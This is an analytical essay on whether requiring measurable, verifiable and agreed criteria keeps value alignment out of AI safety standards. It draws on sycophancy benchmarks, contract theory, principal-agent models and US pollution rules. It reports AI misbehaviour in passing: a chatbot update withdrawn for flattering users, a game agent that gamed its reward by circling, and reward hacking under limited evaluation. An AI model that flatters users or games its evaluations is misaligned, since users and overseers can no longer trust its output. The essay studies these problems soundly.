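# Does requiring measurable metrics push value alignment out of AI safety standards?

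## What AI safety standards are and what the claim says

On April 29, 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft list of generative AI risks, in which one entry mentioned "misalignment or mis-specification of goals". When NIST published the final list that July in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the entry no longer included the phrase.

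The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, had quoted the phrase in its *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) and asked for more, namely a separate category for misalignment, but got less. One explanation, which extends well beyond NIST, is that the people who write AI safety standards admit a property only if somebody can measure it or check it, or if the parties agree on it. On this account, human values are hard to measure, check or agree on, so standards leave out the question of whether an AI system respects them. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025), a proposal for testing models against human-rights risks, contains a short version of this worry, that metrics "may obscure or exclude harms that are difficult to quantify". Whether the explanation holds depends on how we define several words that people use loosely, including "standard".

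### Laws, standards, guides and company frameworks

A standard is a document of requirements or guidance that a recognised body has approved and that people can use to check a product or an organisation. A law, by contrast, comes from a legislature and binds everyone it covers, and courts and regulators enforce it. The best-known standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares ISO and IEC standards with the documents that AI companies write for themselves. The standards have a more mature vocabulary, but they are abstract and slow to change; ISO reviews each of its own every five years. They also rest on consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. Consensus doesn't require unanimity,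 though a determined minority can still hold up a text.

Standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires them. The European Commission can request a standard, known as a harmonised standard, to support a law. Once the EU officially cites it, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with that law.

NIST's 2024 document is another type, a risk-management guide. A government agency wrote it for voluntary use, with help from an open working group. It describes risks and suggested actions, which each organisation adapts to its own needs and tolerance for risk.

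AI developers write their own company frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all have one, usually built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises extra protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these documents as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organisations now use. It also finds that they focus on a subset of risks and that no standardised external audit exists. A law can require a developer to publish a framework, but the developer still writes it. The NIST guide and the company documents are both safety frameworks, in which an agency or a company sets out which AI risks it manages and how, without needing a standards body's approval.

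These differences affect how plausible the claim is for each kind of document. It must be possible to fail a standard, so its drafters have a practical reason to insist on wording that an auditor can check. People writing a voluntary guide have much less reason to do so.

### What "value alignment" covers

Value alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals and conduct fit human values or intentions. When a chatbot calls a user's weak business plan brilliant, researchers call the habit sycophancy, and MIRI gave it to NIST as an example of misalignment. Whether it counts as misalignment depends on whether the chatbot is supposed to fit human values or human intentions.

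An AI could be aligned with the intentions of the people who build or use it. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, counts an AI as aligned when its goals match those that its designers intend or endorse. By that definition, a chatbot that flatters users is aligned if its designers wanted users to enjoy themselves and come back. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI aims for models "aligned with the needs of users and developers". OpenAI has explained that it doesn't go further because, if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

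The chatbot could instead be supposed to fit ethical values, in which case the false praise is wrong however much the user likes it. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, uses a thought experiment to show that a morally faultless robot could ignore its owners' intentions and be useless to them. Philosophers discover the one true moral theory, and engineers build it into every robot. A family sends its robot out for the weekly shopping, and it never returns because it has worked out that digging wells for the world's poorest people matters more.

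AI systems can also be aligned with society's norms. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) distinguish values, which are broad priorities such as equality, from norms, which are expectations about conduct in a given role, such as disclosing one's sources. Moral judgments, such as that lying is wrong, are a third category. Effusive praise may fit the norms for a chatbot that hosts a birthday party but seriously violate the norms for one that reviews medical decisions.

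Researchers often don't specify what they want to align a system to. Dönmez and Falenska labelled 281 papers by their alignment target, and the most common label was "underspecified". In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values and 91% named no particular group of people whose values should count, yet 90% treated values as measurable. The sample makes that last result more likely, because it consists of papers citing four well-known works on training models from human feedback, a method designed to turn people's preferences into scores. The readers also agreed on only about 75% of their verdicts about whether a paper defined values. Even with these limitations, the finding fits poorly with a simple version of the claim, because most of these researchers treated values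 as measurable without saying what they were.

Flattery is narrower than value alignment. It is a behavioural property, meaning something a system tends to do, rather than a capability, meaning something it is able to do. Nearly any modern chatbot can write a gushing compliment on request, but whether it tends to gush at people who want an honest opinion is a separate question that needs a different kind of evidence. One good demonstration proves a capability, but to show that a system does not flatter, a tester has to rule the behaviour out in situations that nobody has tried. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) therefore argues that a test score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed.

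A system's behaviour also does not establish what goals it has. Apollo Research points out that a model may flatter merely because of patterns in its training data, not as a strategy. A standard could therefore regulate flattery in detail without addressing value alignment, so a fair test of the claim has to track both behaviour and value alignment.

### Measurable, verifiable, agreed

A property is measurable if there is a metric for it, meaning a defined procedure that produces a number or a grade. A requirement is verifiable if an independent person can check whether a product or company fulfils it, with or without a number. Agreement between the parties is separate from both. Four invented requirements for the flattering chatbot show how independently measurability, verifiability and agreement can vary.

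| Requirement | Measurable? | Verifiable? | Agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a user asks "are you sure?", the chatbot gives up a correct answer in at most 5% of test cases | Yes | Yes | Probably, though people will haggle over the 5% |
| The chatbot's replies stay below a set score for excited praise | Yes | Yes | No, since many users like it |
| The developer tests for flattery before every release and keeps the results | It sets no score | Yes, from the records | More easily, since it sets no limit |
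| The chatbot serves the user's real interests | No | No | Yes, until someone asks what those are |

Process requirements, such as keeping records of tests, specify steps to carry out and document but do not set a result to achieve. A numerical score is not necessarily verifiable. If only the developer can run the test because it uses private conversations, everyone else has to trust the score.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models asked only "are you sure?" changed their answers on 46% of classification items, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Some changes can be a model correcting its own mistake, so *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts only changes from a right answer to a wrong one. It also measures how often a model echoes the user's opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy, and how far it protects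 the user's self-image in social and moral dilemmas. A chatbot could do well on one of these tests and badly on another. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) found five main ways of measuring sycophancy, based on different ideas of what it is, which makes studies hard to compare.

The difficulty is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named for. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* reviews work that found sycophancy scores shift substantially when the user's input is phrased as a question instead of an assertion. The automated judges that assign the scores have often never been checked against human perception. Newer tests are designed to measure sycophancy more accurately. The one in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) grades each user's claim for validity, stakes and openness, so that agreeing with a user who is right does not count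 as sycophancy.

Better measurement does not by itself produce agreement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a measure, developed over four studies, that works with both human and automated raters. Its excitement component is linked with a good impression of the chatbot, while its obsequiousness component is not. A committee using this scale as its metric would still have to argue about how much excitement is too much.

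The opposite happened in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it for flattering users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt slightly off", but trial users liked it and the company went ahead. OpenAI explained that the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while its tests for deception served more to track progress. FXStreet (2025) reported that the company had discussed sycophancy for some time but had no specific way of tracking it. So people inside the company had recognised a behavioural problem that nobody had measured, and the company launched the update because of favourable measurements of something else. This was a product decision that involved no standards committee. OpenAI later promised to build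 tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch, which is evidence against the gloomier reading.

### Three premises and four fates

An inclusion criterion is a stated condition that a risk or property must meet to enter a standard or framework. With that term, the claim comes to three premises, and it needs all of them:

1. The authors of standards and frameworks apply such criteria, turning properties away for want of a metric, a means of checking or an agreement.
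2. Value alignment fails the criteria.
3. Value alignment would have got in if the criteria had not been there.

"Turning away" from a hard-to-measure property can mean omission, deferral, relocation or substitution. Omission means leaving the property out of the standard. MIRI saw this danger and asked NIST to make clear that a risk is not small just because it is difficult to measure. Deferral means postponing the property for research. NIST's draft plan for AI standards, as summarized by JD Supra, put the interaction between humans and AI among the topics that first need "significant foundational work". Relocation moves the property into process rules or non-binding guidance, as when a developer must assess the risk of flattery but faces no limit on flattery itself. Substitution replaces the property with a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands for it. The rate of flipped answers is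 a proxy for flattery, and preferences are a proxy for values. Of the papers that Smart and colleagues read, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values before any standards committee took up the subject.

Omission plainly supports the claim, but the others have to be judged case by case. A two-year postponement is different from one that never ends, and a process rule checked by an auditor may do more for users than a vague sentence about human values. Substitution is harmless if the proxy has good construct validity, but current tests are often weak at capturing abstract concepts such as deception or a tendency to seek power, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda.

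Showing that authors apply the criteria requires a written condition and some sign that they used it. Written conditions are easy to find. ISO's drafting rules call for verifiable requirements, and NIST confined its final list to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base", which requires evidence but not necessarily a metric. Ziosi and colleagues list measurability among the criteria that future standards might use to decide which risks are in scope. An unmeasured property that is included anyway counts against the premise. For instance, NIST's list includes environmental impacts, although NIST says in the same document that there is no agreed method for estimating them.

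Invalid tests and lasting disputes over whose values count support the premise that value alignment fails the criteria, while a valid test would count against it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's written specification, so a developer can measure conformity to a fixed text. Those tests don't measure whether the text itself fits anybody's values. It also matters which criterion value alignment fails, because research can supply a missing metric, but a missing agreement needs negotiation, and sometimes no amount of negotiation will produce one.

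The counterfactual premise is the hardest to establish. Strong support would be a drafting record in which someone gives the lack of a metric as the reason for a deletion, or a property that entered a standard soon after a good test for it appeared. If value alignment is equally absent from documents that never required measurability, that requirement cannot be the whole cause. Other omissions already suggest that it isn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that company frameworks give less emphasis to non-consensual intimate imagery, which is concrete enough to count.

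A standard could omit value alignment because of politics, a narrow legal mandate, or a different idea of what safety is. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues from safety engineering that value alignment is a system requirement, a statement of what the system should do to satisfy somebody's intent, rather than a safety property. For example, it is a requirement that a self-driving car choose the right lane for its turn. Safety, on this view, begins with the harm the car may do to others while carrying out that intent, such as crossing a lane boundary and forcing another driver to brake hard. If Khlaaf is right, a committee of safety engineers would leave value alignment out even if it had a perfect metric. The committee would still have to address flattery that causes harm, since a chatbot that cheers on a user in a mental-health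 crisis is a hazard by any engineer's definition.

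## Theoretical arguments for and against the claim

### Whether value alignment is a safety property

The first objection to consider is Khlaaf's, that value alignment is a system requirement and not a safety property. If this is right, requiring measurable metrics explains little about why AI safety standards leave value alignment out.

Khlaaf argues that stakeholders' intent and needs are subjective human values, so matching a system to those values is one more requirement for it to meet. Engineers of safety-critical systems use "safety" to mean preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and Khlaaf denies that value alignment is even a subset of safety in this sense.

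In the example of the self-driving car choosing a lane for its turn, the safety requirement sets a numerical limit. The car may not cross a lane boundary if that would force anyone travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. For a braking driver, that means losing about 7 km/h every second. A car that cuts in front of a van to reach the turning lane meets the system requirement but breaks the safety requirement. If it instead stays in the wrong lane and misses its turn, its passengers are late but nobody is hurt, and it meets the safety requirement while failing the system requirement.

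Khlaaf's practical worry is that AI companies will call a system safe because it does what they intended. The worry is reasonable, since a system can do what its makers wanted and still injure bystanders. But it is a reason to do a hazard analysis as well as alignment work, and it justifies excluding alignment only from documents that cover safety alone.

Another reply, on the engineers' own terms, is that a goal nobody intended is itself a hazard. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded an AI system for points. The system scored well by spinning in circles around the targets and never finished the race. A real boat circling in a harbour would endanger people nearby because of the gap between the goal its designers intended and the one they specified. Khlaaf's account of safety can include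 this case, because it also covers "failures arising in an attempt to meet said intent".

Under the reply, a safety standard would cover value alignment only where a mismatch between goal and intention can hurt somebody. It would not cover Baum's robot, which digs wells instead of fetching the shopping, because the robot is misaligned with its owners but harms no one. Nor would it cover flattery that merely pleases.

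Even the hazardous part then needs a risk rating. Khlaaf rates risks by severity and likelihood. One worked example rates biased output from a language model "critical" in severity and "occasional" in likelihood, which means a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Rating the hazard "pursues a goal that nobody gave it" in the same way also requires measurement, because somebody has to estimate how often it will happen, although the bands are wide enough for a rough guess.

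The case for keeping alignment out of safety standards also rests partly on measurability. Khlaaf calls alignment measures "subjective at best", and Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, separate safety from alignment because alignment lacks a well-definable target. So when a committee drops value alignment as out of scope, it may be hard to tell afterwards whether the reason was scope or measurability.

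### The circularity argument

Value alignment might be impossible to measure. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a benchmark for alignment has to compare what a system pursues with what people really want from it, which requires a formal statement of what people really want. Developers have no such statement, so they train their systems on proxies. If they could reliably measure the gap between the proxy and the true goal, they would use that measure to build a better proxy. They can't build one, so they must lack the measure too. LaCroix concludes that for sufficiently complex goals, "measuring degrees of misalignment is impossible in principle".

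Predictive policing is an example. Its stated aim is to reduce crime by sending patrols where they will do the most good. Nobody can observe future crime, so developers train the system on past arrests, which mostly reflect where the police have been. More patrols produce more arrests in the same districts, and developers then train the next version on those arrests. An auditor would need true crime figures to measure how far the system has strayed from its aim, but if developers had those figures, they would have trained the system on them instead of on arrests.

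The argument is strong against a measure of everything people want but weaker against partial measures, because people can often recognise a failure without being able to define success. No one has fully defined a good boat race, but anyone watching the circling boat could have counted the laps it finished. A test for flipped answers works similarly because the tester already knows which answers are right. LaCroix concedes that checking whether a proxy captures the goal may be feasible for simple, well-specified tasks. The disagreement is then about how many of the properties that matter can be broken into pieces simple enough to check.

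The step from "no better proxy" to "no measure" is also questionable. Fifty people reading a thousand chatbot replies might produce a decent audit. They could not score the far larger number of replies that training may use. If a developer trained on their verdicts, the chatbot would learn to please those fifty people. A measure can therefore be good enough for an audit even if it is useless as a training target. However, a standard that publishes its metric gives developers a reason to train on it.

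Smart and colleagues report a related argument by Arvan that reliable alignment is provably impossible, because any finite record of good behaviour is compatible with infinitely many misaligned rules that would produce bad behaviour later. The premise is true, but the same reasoning would rule out certifying brakes. People certify brakes even though a finite record of good braking is also compatible with later failure.

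Comparative measures avoid the need for a correct answer altogether. In the method of Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, two language models reply to the same scenario. A third model receives a written list of principles, called a constitution, and judges which reply fits it better. The judge doesn't know which models wrote the replies, and the writers never see the constitution. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie. From many such verdicts the researchers estimate T_ij, the share of its trust that judge i places in model j, and then give each model the score

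t_j = Σ_i t_i T_ij.

So a judge's verdicts count for more if the judge itself scores well. The equation has a definite solution, although this looks circular too. If model A assigns 60% of its trust to itself and 40% to model B, while B assigns 30% to A and 70% to itself, the only scores that satisfy the rule and add up to 1 are 3/7 for A and 4/7 for B.

Chang and colleagues found that the method's judgments agree closely with those of human evaluators, but its limits matter more for a standard. It averages over scenarios, so it could miss a rare but disastrous failure. It ranks models without setting a pass mark, so one model will come top even if all of them are unkind. It also assumes that a model that fits the constitution better is a better judge of other models. Chang and colleagues think this is probably true for kindness but may not be for plain speaking.

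Above all, somebody has to choose the constitution. LaCroix would expect this, having argued that a system is aligned only to some degree and relative to some person or group. A committee that insists on a metric could still accept a score for how well a system follows a specified text, or a test for a specified failure. Either would be a substitute for value alignment, and the worth of the substitute would depend partly on who chose the text.

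### Why drafters leave things out

Economists and lawyers have long studied why contracts have gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect their explanations in order to compare contracts with the reward functions that developers give to AI systems. One explanation, which is very close to the claim's first premise, is that drafters leave out a contingency or an action when nobody can observe it, or when a court could not verify it at reasonable cost. These explanations apply fairly well to standards if an auditor takes the place of the court.

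The same list offers several other explanations for the same gap:

- The drafters didn't think of the problem.
- They thought of it and judged that drafting a clause would cost too much.
- They expect to renegotiate once they know more, or they are content to let a third party settle the matter if a dispute arises.
- One side keeps quiet because raising the problem would reveal something it prefers to hide. A developer who knows that its chatbot flatters people might well not bring up flattery in committee.

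A good new metric would not address most of these reasons for leaving out a clause, so a missing clause is weak evidence that measurability is the cause. Some of the reasons also lead to different outcomes for the property. Planned renegotiation defers it, and leaving the matter to a third party is similar to relocating it.

A gap in the text doesn't always release anyone from a duty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas, but the parties surely didn't mean to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for peas that have gone bad. Law and custom supply the missing terms. Similarly, a developer may still be liable for flattery under consumer law even if its standard doesn't cover it.

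In contract theory, parties sometimes leave out measurable terms that they could easily have specified. They do this because a strict rule on those terms would change how people divide their effort between tasks, and so encourage bad behaviour on the points the contract can't specify.

### One measured task and one unmeasured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks for an employer who can pay only for measurable results. Its leading example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the tests covered.

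In an invented case that fits their assumptions, a developer spends effort t₁ on properties that a standard measures and t₂ on value alignment, which the standard doesn't measure. The developer's disutility from this effort is (t₁ + t₂ − 10)²/2, so the developer is glad to work up to a total of 10, and each unit beyond that is a greater burden than the last. The public benefit is √(t₁t₂), so neither kind of work benefits the public without the other.

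With no reward, the developer chooses a total of 10, where the cost is zero. Any split of that total costs the same, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. The principal prefers 5 and 5, which gives a benefit of √25 = 5.

Now let the standard bring a reward of 1 for each unit of t₁, perhaps through sales to customers who demand certification. The developer maximises

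t₁ − (t₁ + t₂ − 10)²/2.

Moving a unit of effort from t₂ to t₁ leaves the cost unchanged and earns the developer 1 more, so the developer cuts t₂ to 0. The developer then raises t₁ until the marginal cost of effort, t₁ − 10, equals the reward of 1, which happens at t₁ = 11. The developer works harder than before and is better off by 10.5, but the public benefit is √(11 × 0) = 0.

This case shows why omission would matter, but it assumes that the standard leaves t₂ out and so can't show that omission occurs. The result is also extreme, since a reward of 0.01 would eliminate t₂ just as completely. That is because the developer here can swap one kind of effort for the other without loss and has no reason of its own to prefer a mix.

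Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the conclusion changes if doing one task makes the other easier. Suppose engineers who investigate failed flattery tests learn things that help with alignment generally, and the cost becomes

(t₁ − 5)²/2 + (t₂ − 5)²/2 − (t₁ − 5)(t₂ − 5)/2.

Without a reward, the developer again sets both t₁ and t₂ to 5. The same reward of 1 for t₁ alone raises t₁ to about 6.3, t₂ to about 5.7, and the benefit from 5 to about 6. Whether a narrow metric crowds out alignment work or increases it is therefore an empirical question about how AI developers work.

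A principal who understands this problem may still protect the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when that task is vital and competes for effort with the measured one, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for either. They use this result to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though completion time is easy to measure. The homeowner also wants courtesy and attention to detail, and a builder rushing to earn a bonus would skimp on them. Contracts for commercial buildings often do include such clauses, since commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality. The homeowner's contract omits the measurable property to protect the unmeasurable one, which is the reverse of what the claim predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention other remedies, such as restricting competing activities or giving measurable and unmeasurable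 tasks to different people.

The same mathematics applies one level down, where the developer is the principal and the AI system is the agent. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, suppose that developers evaluate fewer dimensions of quality than they care about. A dimension with true importance w gets a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w in the system's behaviour if the evaluation rewards it at rate r, and only (1 − λ)w if the evaluation leaves it out. Here λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the system is driven by the evaluation rather than by goals it has adopted as its own. If w and r are both 1 and λ is one half, an evaluated dimension gets a weight of 1 and an unevaluated one gets one half. The neglect is milder than in the two-task case, but Wang and Huang prove that some remains whenever λ is above zero.

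Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI systems use more tools, because each pair of tools can go wrong in its own way. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools give at least 5,050. A developer who runs five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and at most 10% with 100. These percentages depend on each check covering a single dimension, but one broad judgment by a competent person may cover many. Still, the argument is a reason to doubt that a missing metric is the whole problem, because adding a good test for flattery would shift the neglect to whatever the evaluation still misses.

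### The arithmetic of consensus

Disagreement can keep a property out of a standard even when everyone accepts the metric. Suppose each of 30 parties on a committee independently objects to a clause with probability 0.02. The chance that nobody objects is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. If the probability is 0.10, the chance falls to 0.90³⁰, or about 4%, even if the clause sets a limit on flattery that can be measured perfectly.

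These figures assume that a clause needs unanimous support. Real consensus rules let a committee override some objections, such as those that are minor or that the objectors don't maintain. If the committee could override up to three objectors, the contentious clause would pass about 65% of the time. The figures also assume that members object independently, which is doubtful. Companies in the same business tend to object together, which makes a meeting with no objections more likely than the formula suggests. It also means that objections tend to come from a group, which is harder to override.

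The calculation suggests that drafters will try to make clauses less likely to draw objections. Rewording a clause so that each party's chance of objecting drops from 10% to 2% raises the chance of unopposed passage from 4% to 55%. One way to reduce objections is to be vague. LaCroix notes that as a group grows, the values all its members share shrink to abstractions such as justice and welfare, which are too coarse to guide an AI system. A clause saying that AI should respect human values would probably please the whole committee, but no auditor could check it, and a version precise enough to check could lose the committee's support. Value alignment can therefore fail because a body requires both agreement and verifiability, even though some version of it would satisfy each requirement alone.

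Another way to reduce objections is to require a procedure, such as keeping records of flattery tests, in place of a result.

### Technology, performance and management rules

A regulator may have good reason to choose such procedures even when nobody objects to anything stricter. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or steps. Performance-based rules set a result and let the firm decide how to reach it. Management-based rules require the firm to study its own risks and plan how to control them. For the flattering chatbot, a technology-based rule might prescribe a training method, and a performance-based rule might cap the rate of flipped answers. A management-based rule would require the developer to work out where flattery could do harm and decide how to watch for it.

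The choice depends on how much it costs the government to measure results, how similar firms are, and how much they change over time.

| | Similar firms, stable technology | Dissimilar firms or changing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Results cheap to measure | Technology or performance rules | Performance rules |
| Results costly to measure | Technology rules | Management rules |

Coglianese and Lazer use food safety as one of their cases. American meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", which is little help against microbes. Laboratory tests cover only a few samples, and the meat sometimes has to ship before the results arrive. Since the 1990s, regulators have therefore required each plant to find the points in its process where it can stop contamination, set limits there, monitor them and keep records. The US Department of Agriculture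 also set performance standards for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, so regulators can combine management rules with numerical standards.

AI development seems to belong in the bottom right of the table, since the technology changes quickly and behavioural properties are hard to measure. The framework therefore predicts that value alignment will move into process requirements, whereas the claim in its simplest form predicts that standards will leave it out. ISO's standard for AI management systems is at least a process standard, the type the framework predicts.

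A weakness of the prediction is that Coglianese and Lazer describe what a regulator should choose to reach a public goal at the lowest cost, and they assume the government wants to do this. A committee made up mostly of companies might choose process rules merely because they are easy to comply with.

Process rules can also discourage the work they are meant to produce. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1 million to it, so planning has an expected value of $100,000 before subtracting the cost of planning. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change that helps only the public, and the regulator would then force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the expected value drops to minus $100,000 and the firm prefers not to look. A developer that must fix every form of flattery it documents has the same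 reason to document little.

The remedy is to enforce the planning as well as the follow-through, which requires inspectors who can tell a serious plan from an empty one. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 General Accounting Office report that found meat inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plants' plans.

Management rules also require the regulator to understand the goal in general terms, even if it can't measure progress towards it. Food inspectors meet this condition, since nobody disputes that fewer people should fall ill from meat. A committee writing rules against flattery and deception probably meets it too, because it can describe them well enough for a developer to know what to look for. Value alignment as a whole is more doubtful, because such a rule would have to tell developers whose values to plan for, and a committee that can't agree on this can't state the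 rule's goal.

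## Environmental and workplace regulation

In 1970 the US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit hazardous air pollutants, which cause cancer, birth defects and other serious illness. By 1990 the agency had finished limits for seven. Congress then changed the test that limits had to meet and listed 189 pollutants in the law itself, and EPA has since issued standards for more than 230 categories of industrial source. The pollutants were as dangerous and as hard to study after the change as before it, so the change is close to a natural experiment on the claim.

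### Toxic air pollutants before and after 1990

Under section 112 of the 1970 Clean Air Act, EPA had to list a pollutant and then set a limit that gave "an ample margin of safety to protect public health". It therefore needed a risk assessment for each substance to work out how much illness a given concentration would cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) names the eight pollutants that EPA listed between 1970 and 1990: beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, asbestos, benzene, radionuclides, arsenic and coke oven emissions. EPA set limits for coke ovens only after 1990.

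Carcinogens with no known safe dose caused most of the difficulty. If no level is safe, the only limit that protects health with a margin of safety is zero, and zero emissions would have shut down whole industries. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled in a case about vinyl chloride that EPA should first decide what level was "safe" without considering cost, and that safe need not mean free of all risk. EPA could then consider cost when it added the margin. By then the programme was seventeen years old and had achieved little.

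A missing metric explains only part of this delay. If better science had confirmed that a pollutant had no safe level, EPA would have been even more reluctant to list it. The agency held back because the safe level was both uncertain and decisive under the rule.

The 1990 amendments rearranged the process as follows:

1. Congress listed the 189 pollutants, so EPA no longer had to make a case for each. Anyone who wants a substance removed needs adequate data that it can't reasonably be expected to do harm.
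2. EPA lists the kinds of plant that emit them. A plant is a "major source" if it can emit 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of any combination. Smaller sources, such as dry cleaners, usually face milder rules.
3. For each category of major source, EPA sets a limit based on what control technology can achieve. The U.S. Code asks for the "maximum degree of reduction" that the agency judges achievable, taking cost into account. For existing plants in a large category, the limit must at least match the average of the best-performing 12%.
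4. Eight years later, EPA checks how much risk remains and decides whether to tighten the limit.

Suppose a category has 50 plants. The best 12%, or six plants, emit 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 grams of a solvent per tonne of product, an average of 3. The other 44 plants then have to get down to 3 grams, even if nobody knows how many cancers 3 grams will cause.

Congress kept the question about health but moved it from the start of the process to a later review. It also let EPA drop a category of source from the rules if the lifetime cancer risk from it is one in a million or less. Congress acted without agreement on the size of the problem. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* gives the toll as 1,000 to 3,000 cancer deaths a year in one paragraph and 300 to 1,500 in the next.

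Before 1990, regulators deferred setting standards for most toxic pollutants, and Congress ended the deferral by replacing the criterion. This is good evidence for the claim's third premise, that a property would have been included in a standard if the criterion hadn't been there. Two facts weaken this evidence. First, Congress also set deadlines, with standards for forty categories due within two years and the rest within ten, and the deadlines alone might have sped things up. Second, the new limits are just as numerical as the old ones. Inspectors could always measure chimney emissions but lacked a figure for the harm those emissions did.

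### Permits that prescribe only a result

A regulator can also try to forbid a bad outcome without specifying how to prevent it. The EPA did this with San Francisco's sewage, and in 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not.

The Clean Water Act requires a permit for discharging pollutants into US waters from a pipe or similar source. As PennFuture's *2025 Supreme Court Environmental Decisions Recap* explains, a permit's limits may be numeric, such as a range of acidity, or narrative, meaning written in words. Under two narrative conditions in San Francisco's permit, the city's discharges could not contribute to a breach of the water-quality standards for the ocean they flowed into, and they could not create pollution or a nuisance. The city could decide how to meet these conditions.

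The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 on March 4, 2025 that EPA has no authority to make a permit holder responsible for the quality of the receiving water, according to SCOTUSblog's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Justice Alito wrote for the majority that EPA itself must work out the necessary steps. Ballotpedia's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency* quotes Justice Barrett's reply in dissent that the permit did limit discharges, since it allowed only those that kept the water up to standard, and merely left the planning to the city. In *City & County of San Francisco v. USEPA* (2025), the Ninth Circuit then struck the two conditions and sent the permit back to EPA.

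The majority did not reject limits written in words. It accepted narrative limits that tell a city what to do, such as following specified operating practices. Its difficulty was with shared responsibility. If two towns each add 60 units of bacteria to a bay with a limit of 100, the total is 120. A water sample can measure the bacteria, but it can't show which permit holder broke the standard, because either town alone would have met it.

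A rule that "chatbots must not make the public more credulous" would have the same defect, however good the test for credulity. The remedy in both cases is to regulate something closer to the source. For San Francisco, EPA has to turn the goal into specific steps or limits on what leaves the pipe. The ruling interprets one statute, so Congress could reverse it, but it shows that a regulator may need more than a clear and measurable goal.

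### Health benefits without a dollar value

Before issuing a major rule, US agencies usually estimate its costs and benefits in dollars. For air rules, most of the benefits have come from fewer early deaths and illnesses caused by ozone and by PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on these health benefits. In its analysis of a rule for new gas turbines, EPA (2026) explained that past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It would still estimate tons of pollution, but would not put a dollar value on the effects until it was confident enough in its models. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that, according to an internal email, political appointees planned to put similar language into all new clean-air rules.

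Some of EPA's complaint is fair. When the agency lacked time for full modelling, it multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, as if a ton released upwind of a large city did the same harm as one released in a desert. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, published by the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, responds that the agency had used peer-reviewed methods for decades. EPA also objected that it had published single figures where a range would have been more honest, a problem it could fix by publishing ranges.

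The agency held costs to a lower standard. The same analysis estimates the turbine rule's net savings at $33.8 million to $87.0 million through 2032, at one of its two discount rates, although it describes its turbine data as potentially "a notable source of uncertainty". Utility Dive reports that the final rule will cut nitrogen oxides by up to 296 tons a year by 2032, compared with 2,659 tons under the earlier proposal, but readers can't weigh the difference in tons against the savings in dollars.

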